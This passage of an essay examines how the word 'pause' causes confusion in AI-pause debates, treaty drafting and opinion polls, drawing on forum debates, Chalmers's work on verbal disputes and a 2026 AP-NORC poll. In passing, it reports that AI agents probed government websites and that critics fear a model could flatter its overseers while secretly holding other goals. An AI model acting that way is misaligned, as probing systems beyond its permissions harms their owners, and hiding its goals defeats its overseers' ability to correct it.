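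Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have employee-like access, so they may be able to see much of this. Their findings would help the public only if the evaluators could publish them. Checking a stated compute limit would take less information, because the evaluators would need each run's total compute but not the company's earlier plans or its reasons for changing them.

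## Using a shared definition in debates and opinion polls

In an online debate in September 2023, almost three years before OpenAI announced a pause, people were already talking past one another about pauses. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the same open letter. Yet *Pause For Thought* records that much of the discussion was "just clarifying what everyone was fighting about". Most participants posted an essay and hardly engaged with anyone else's. A shared definition would have saved them some of this clarifying, but only where they disagreed about what "pause" meant rather than about the policy.

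### Misunderstandings in the pause debate

In *How could a moratorium fail?*, posted on 22 September 2023, six days after the debate opened, David Manheim complained that misleading terms had led opponents to argue against the wrong policy. But he was also surprised to find that a "non-trivial group" wanted to roll AI back to before GPT-4 for safety reasons. That would mean withdrawing models people already used, which a limit on new training runs doesn't do. Opponents who pictured something drastic were therefore sometimes describing a policy that people did support.

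Manheim himself wanted restrictions, so this is a supporter's view of what opponents got wrong. Matthew Barnett, an opponent, argued with him in the comments on his own essay about indefinite pauses. Manheim said that nobody in the debate, with the partial exception of Rob Bensinger, was discussing a pause like the one in the 2023 letter. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed that letter, that many others had called for an "indefinite pause", and that he was entitled to take their words at face value. He took a moratorium to mean that nobody would build the technology at all until the moratorium ended. They also disagreed about another participant, the campaigner Holly Elmore. Barnett thought she wanted the letter's kind of pause, while Manheim thought she wanted developers to prove their models safe before going ahead.

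Both had a point, because Manheim knew what he and his allies meant, while Barnett was writing for people who had seen only the public slogans.

The EA Forum also has an index page, *AI moratorium*, for posts about "a temporary or permanent pause on AI capabilities research". One post listed there, *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium* from July 2025, is about the moratorium on state AI laws. Someone may have filed it there because it was loosely relevant, but a reader who went by the title would think the Senate had rejected an AI pause.

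In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, a supporter wants the United States to negotiate a pause with China that each country could check and enforce. The opponent keeps answering that America can't pause unilaterally. The supporter asks whether the real objection is that China would refuse to sign or would cheat, that AI's benefits are too great to delay, or that people would lose the chatbots they use now, but the opponent shows no interest in any of these. The supporter then quotes PauseAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, to show that all of them reject a unilateral pause. Krueger's plan starts with a conditional pause among company leaders, followed by one between the United States and China, and then an international one.

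The dialogue is good evidence of what frustrates supporters, but Alexander wrote both parts and quotes no real opponent, so it is poor evidence of how often opponents make this mistake. The supporter in the dialogue also says that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause. That may have been true of the campaigners, but by November Eli Lifland was arguing for an early American halt, hoping that China would then negotiate.

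The supporter uses the word "pause" inconsistently too. It first means a halt by two countries, then an agreed red line that would trigger a halt later, and then an arrangement in which both countries "slow down training new AIs". An opponent could fairly have asked which of these the supporter was proposing.

### When a dispute is only about a word

A dispute is verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them. The first example in the philosopher David Chalmers's 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes* comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves about on the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, then east, then south, then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Distinguishing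 these two meanings resolves the dispute.

Chalmers defines a verbal dispute, roughly, as one that arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means, and a partly verbal dispute as one that arises only partly for that reason. He also mentions verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. The 2023 letter, which many of the debaters had signed but none would defend, looks like an example.

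His test for a verbal dispute has three steps:

1. Bar the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence, in the words that remain, that the parties still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute.
3. If they find one, argue about that sentence. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, such as "frontier" or "safe", the parties can bar that too. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that the question can't be asked without them. That may be true of "good", but the parties can easily ask about a halt to training runs without using the word "pause".

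Some people called Anthropic's delay in November 2026 a pause, and Dario Amodei didn't. Without using the word, both sides can agree that the company put off pre-training one model from November until at least January and carried on with other work. Their dispute over whether this was a pause is therefore about the meaning of the word. Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether the delay made anyone safer.

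Chalmers also suggests numbering a word's meanings. Pause₁ could be a ban on training runs above a compute threshold, and pause₂ a stop to all improvement in AI. Finke's claim that a compute cap won't pause AI development would then mean that pause₁ won't produce pause₂.

Some arguments about words are still worth having. A judge applying a law that ordered companies to "pause" would have to decide what the word covered. In Chalmers's example, whether a community counts an act as "torture" can greatly change how people feel about it. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people who mean different things by a word can still really disagree, because each is pressing for a particular way of using it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation, though the speakers usually don't announce that they are negotiating and may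 not notice.

An argument over whether Anthropic "paused" could easily be a negotiation of this kind. A campaigner who refuses to call the delay a pause may be trying to stop the company from getting too much credit. Someone who accepts the word may want other companies to see that a delay earns praise. Plunkett and Sundell credit the philosopher Charles Stevenson with a related idea from 1938, the persuasive definition, in which a speaker tries to change what a word applies to while keeping its good or bad associations. "Pause" sounds careful and reversible, so it appeals both to a company that has postponed one run and to a group that wants a halt lasting decades.

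Marques disputes this theory in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Whether or not she is right in general, people who agree on how to use "pause" could still disagree about whether governments should impose one.

### Nora Belrose's objections without the word "pause"

Nora Belrose made the fullest case against pausing in the 2023 debate, so her essay is worth testing. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she distinguished the ideal pause, which supporters would impose on the world if they could, from the realistic pause, which governments would adopt if the campaign succeeded. She expected a realistic pause to cover only the United States and some allies, and she directed most of her objections at this version.

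We can test her objections against the model definition given earlier, a treaty that takes effect only when the United States and China have both ratified it. Its main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and its limits rise after five years unless members vote to keep them unchanged. The table restates her objections without using the word "pause".

| Objection in 2023 | Restated for this treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|
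| Safety researchers could use only models like GPT-4 or weaker | They couldn't study models stronger than those that existed at the start | Narrower, but survives |
| Safety research would need government approval | Some safety work would need more further training than the limit allows | Mostly disappears |
| Companies would get round the definition with fewer, better-used parameters | Companies would get more from each permitted FLOP | Parameter loophole disappears; better methods remain |
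| Western countries would stop while China went on | The United States and China would never both ratify | Becomes a prediction that the treaty won't start |
| Illegal laboratories, researchers and investment would move to countries outside | The same, but only for countries other than the United States and China | Smaller, but survives |
| Cheaper hardware would make the rule harder to enforce | The same | Survives |
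| AI would jump ahead when the rule ended | AI would advance unusually fast as the limits rose | Survives |
| Members would fight over when to end it | Members would fight over each vote to hold the limits | Smaller, but survives |
| Members might go to war with countries outside | The same, although the treaty's only stated penalty is denying chips | Survives as a prediction |
| Worldwide enforcement could lead to permanent tyranny | Inspecting large clusters worldwide could lead to permanent tyranny | Survives |

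Most of the objections that disappear or shrink concern details that Belrose had to guess because no text existed. For example, she worried that an official would have to judge whether safety researchers' work might also make AI more capable. The model definition has no such procedure, but the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research, so a version of her objection would apply to that draft.

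She wrote that if major players stayed out, the "pause" wouldn't really be one, because AI capabilities would keep advancing. Supporters agree that capabilities would advance in those countries. On this point, they disagree with her only about whether "pause" means the rule halting training runs above the threshold or the result she had in mind, a halt in AI progress.

Her objection about a sudden jump holds up surprisingly well. She assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so it would be four times as much after five years and 16 times as much after ten. She conceded that lifting the limit gradually would help, but thought progress would still be faster than it would have been without a pause. The model definition illustrates her point, since its limit rises tenfold a year, while the largest training runs have been growing only four-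 to fivefold. This matters less for the first two years, when the limit would be returning to 10²⁶ FLOP, a size companies had already reached in 2025. In the third year it would reach 10²⁷, and developers would be moving beyond earlier sizes at about twice the usual speed, with better methods as well. A drafter who shared her concern could choose a slower rise.

The prediction that countries would stay out most needs an answer. Belrose argued that each government could gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. She doubted that anyone could persuade them all, especially within three to ten years, that AI was as hard to control as the pessimists think. She noted that people in China were among the most optimistic about AI. She also rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, because advanced AI would be far more useful.

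Manheim replied to arguments like these that some arms treaties have worked, and that without cooperation more countries would have nuclear weapons. He also pointed to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue adds that China is behind in the race and so has more reason than America to want it stopped. People can weigh this evidence without settling on a definition of a pause.

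If Belrose is right and China refuses, the treaty's starting condition keeps it from taking effect, and the United States hasn't given up its lead. But she could reply that she was judging the campaign, not the text. People who march for a treaty with China might get a weaker law that binds only American companies, passed by politicians who want to be seen doing something. Defining the goal precisely doesn't prevent that, so supporters have to say what they would do if Congress offered them the weaker law.

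She made much the same point in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*. When a commenter suggested that she was attacking a straw man, she replied that supporters couldn't assume their temporary measure would lead to a global one "just because you called it a stop-gap". She asked whether simply disagreeing about a policy's likely effects was a straw man. Such a disagreement isn't a straw man, and this part of the dispute had been about politics from the start.

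As a rough check for whether a disagreement is part of a larger one, Chalmers asks whether the parties would agree about the larger question if they settled the smaller one, either way. The disagreement over whether other countries would join a pause fails this check. Belrose wrote in a note added to her essay that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because enforcing it would need a form of world government that could become a permanent tyranny. To change her mind, a supporter would have to convince her both that China would sign and that inspectors could watch data centres without acquiring that kind of power. Manheim thought this fear exaggerated, because no treaty so far had led to global tyranny.

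Both issues stemmed from a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Belrose thought researchers were already making models behave well, and that this was easier than raising a child because researchers can read and change every part of a model's network. Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others answered that a model might say nice things to the people who have power over it while secretly having other goals. Someone who agrees with Belrose about this has little reason to want any halt, however carefully drafted.

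*Pause For Thought* quotes a retrospective in which Manheim wrote that Belrose had convinced him the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. He found this heartening, because evidence can change predictions. The table mostly supports his view, because the disagreements that remain after removing the word "pause" are nearly all about what governments, companies and AI systems would do.

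### Arguments for leaving the word vague

A vague text can gather more support than a precise one, and a new campaign may need supporters before it needs details. The 2023 letter had more than 30,000 signatures and drew much attention to the idea of slowing AI. If it had named a limit in FLOP and a condition for ending the halt, people who wanted to wait for stronger models before pausing would have objected to the start date, and those who wanted a total stop would have objected to letting training resume.

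A politician who later took the signatures as support for one particular policy would soon find signers opposing it. One way to avoid this is to ask people to sign only what they agree on and let them add their own views separately. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did this, but some news coverage still described their request imprecisely.

A precise definition can also be a persuasive definition, one that favours one side of the debate. Defining a pause as a limit on training runs makes it sound mild, because people could keep using their chatbots and the definition doesn't mention inspections. A supporter could defend this modest rule in a debate and then campaign for a treaty with inspections, research controls and military force. An opponent could be just as misleading by defining a pause as a treaty backed by airstrikes.

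Leaving the word undefined doesn't prevent either trick and probably makes both easier. It would be fairer for supporters to write down the whole policy they want, including how to enforce it, and for opponents to confirm before the debate that they understand it. Both sides can then use "training pause" to name one part of the policy without having to agree that this is what "pause" really means.

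A third difficulty is that people can agree on the limit and still reach different verdicts. *We're Not Ready* would support an American law against training runs above the level of the leading models, even with weak enforcement at home, no progress on enforcement abroad and no controls on chips or methods, mainly because the law would signal to other countries how serious the threat is. It reaches a different verdict if the same kind of halt rests on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel, even though both versions could set the limit at the same number of FLOP. The limit should still be precise, but other questions about a pause, such as who enforces it and what ends it, need to be settled as well.

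Distinguishing between kinds of pause can also help people work out what they think. *Deconfusing pauses*, a forum post, separates a long-term global moratorium from merely slowing AI down. One reader commented that the post had made them realise how strongly they opposed an indefinite moratorium. They thought that a moratorium of years or decades "could be very good and valuable", but only if it eventually ended, since a permanent one would mean either stopping scientific progress in general or constantly monitoring everyone. Another commenter was inclined to support one lasting well beyond decades. This is only one exchange, on a forum whose users enjoy making distinctions, but it shows that two people who could both support a "Pause AI" protest can disagree about how long the pause should last.

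### What a poll result can support

People answering a poll cannot ask what the pollster means. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow".

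The sample came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so a majority of American adults almost certainly held this view. The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error is wider for each party than for the whole sample, so the Republican majority is less certain. The interviews took place from 24 to 28 September, when OpenAI had reportedly stopped training its latest models after its agents probed government websites. That news may have made some people more worried than usual.

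The 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a training pause. They might instead want better protection for workers, fewer data centres or stricter tests before release. About eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting technological innovation, so at least about 14% must both think AI is moving too fast and want to promote innovation. The overlap is probably larger. Some of them might support a limit on large training runs, and some would surely oppose it.

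A politician could fairly cite the poll to show that most people are uneasy about the pace of AI. Claiming support for a particular law would require asking people about that law. The poll is not evidence against a pause either.

Other common questions would also not show whether a person supports a training pause. Someone could reasonably answer yes to any question in the next table and oppose a pause, or answer no and support one.

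| Question | Could say yes but oppose a training pause | Could say no but support one |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | Someone who wants rules on using AI at work, with no limit on training | Someone who is happy with the pace so far but expects the next models to be dangerous |
| Should companies pause AI for six months? | Someone who thinks this means delaying new products | Someone who thinks six months is too short to be useful |
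| Should the government slow AI down? | Someone who wants companies to pay for the harm their models do | Someone who wants large runs to stop completely |
| Should the law ban superintelligence until it is safe? | Someone who wants larger models that fall short of superintelligence | Someone who thinks nobody can define superintelligence and prefers a limit in FLOP |

The six-month question comes closest to the definition because it is about stopping something, but it works only if respondents understand that training is what would stop. Adding up the yes answers to all four questions as "support for a pause" would repeat the mistake made with the signatures on the 2023 letter.

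A pollster who wanted to measure support for a training pause could ask:

> Suppose the United States, China and other countries agreed that, for five years, nobody could train a new AI model using more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors would check large data centres. People could keep using existing AI models. Would you support or oppose this?

Few respondents would know what 10²⁴ FLOP means, so the question leaves the number out. But respondents then can't tell how strict the limit is. A limit of 10²⁴ would forbid runs like those companies completed in 2025, while a limit of 10²⁷ might not forbid any yet. The pollster could describe the level in words, for example as "less than companies used for their leading models in 2025". The pollster should also ask whether respondents would still support the rule if China refused to join, since Belrose expected that to be the real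 choice.

Each sentence in the question could also sway people's answers. The promise that people can keep existing models probably raises support, and the mention of inspectors may lower it. To find out how much the definition matters, a pollster can split the sample at random, ask one half about "a pause on AI development" with no explanation, and ask the other half the full question. Any large difference between the halves would come from the wording.

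Such an experiment needs a large sample. With a sample like AP-NORC's, each half would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points, and the difference between them a margin of about 5.8. If 60% supported the undefined pause and 56% the defined one, the pollster couldn't tell whether the definition had affected support. Testing four wordings at once, to separate the effect of the inspectors from that of the existing models, would raise the margin on each comparison to about eight points.
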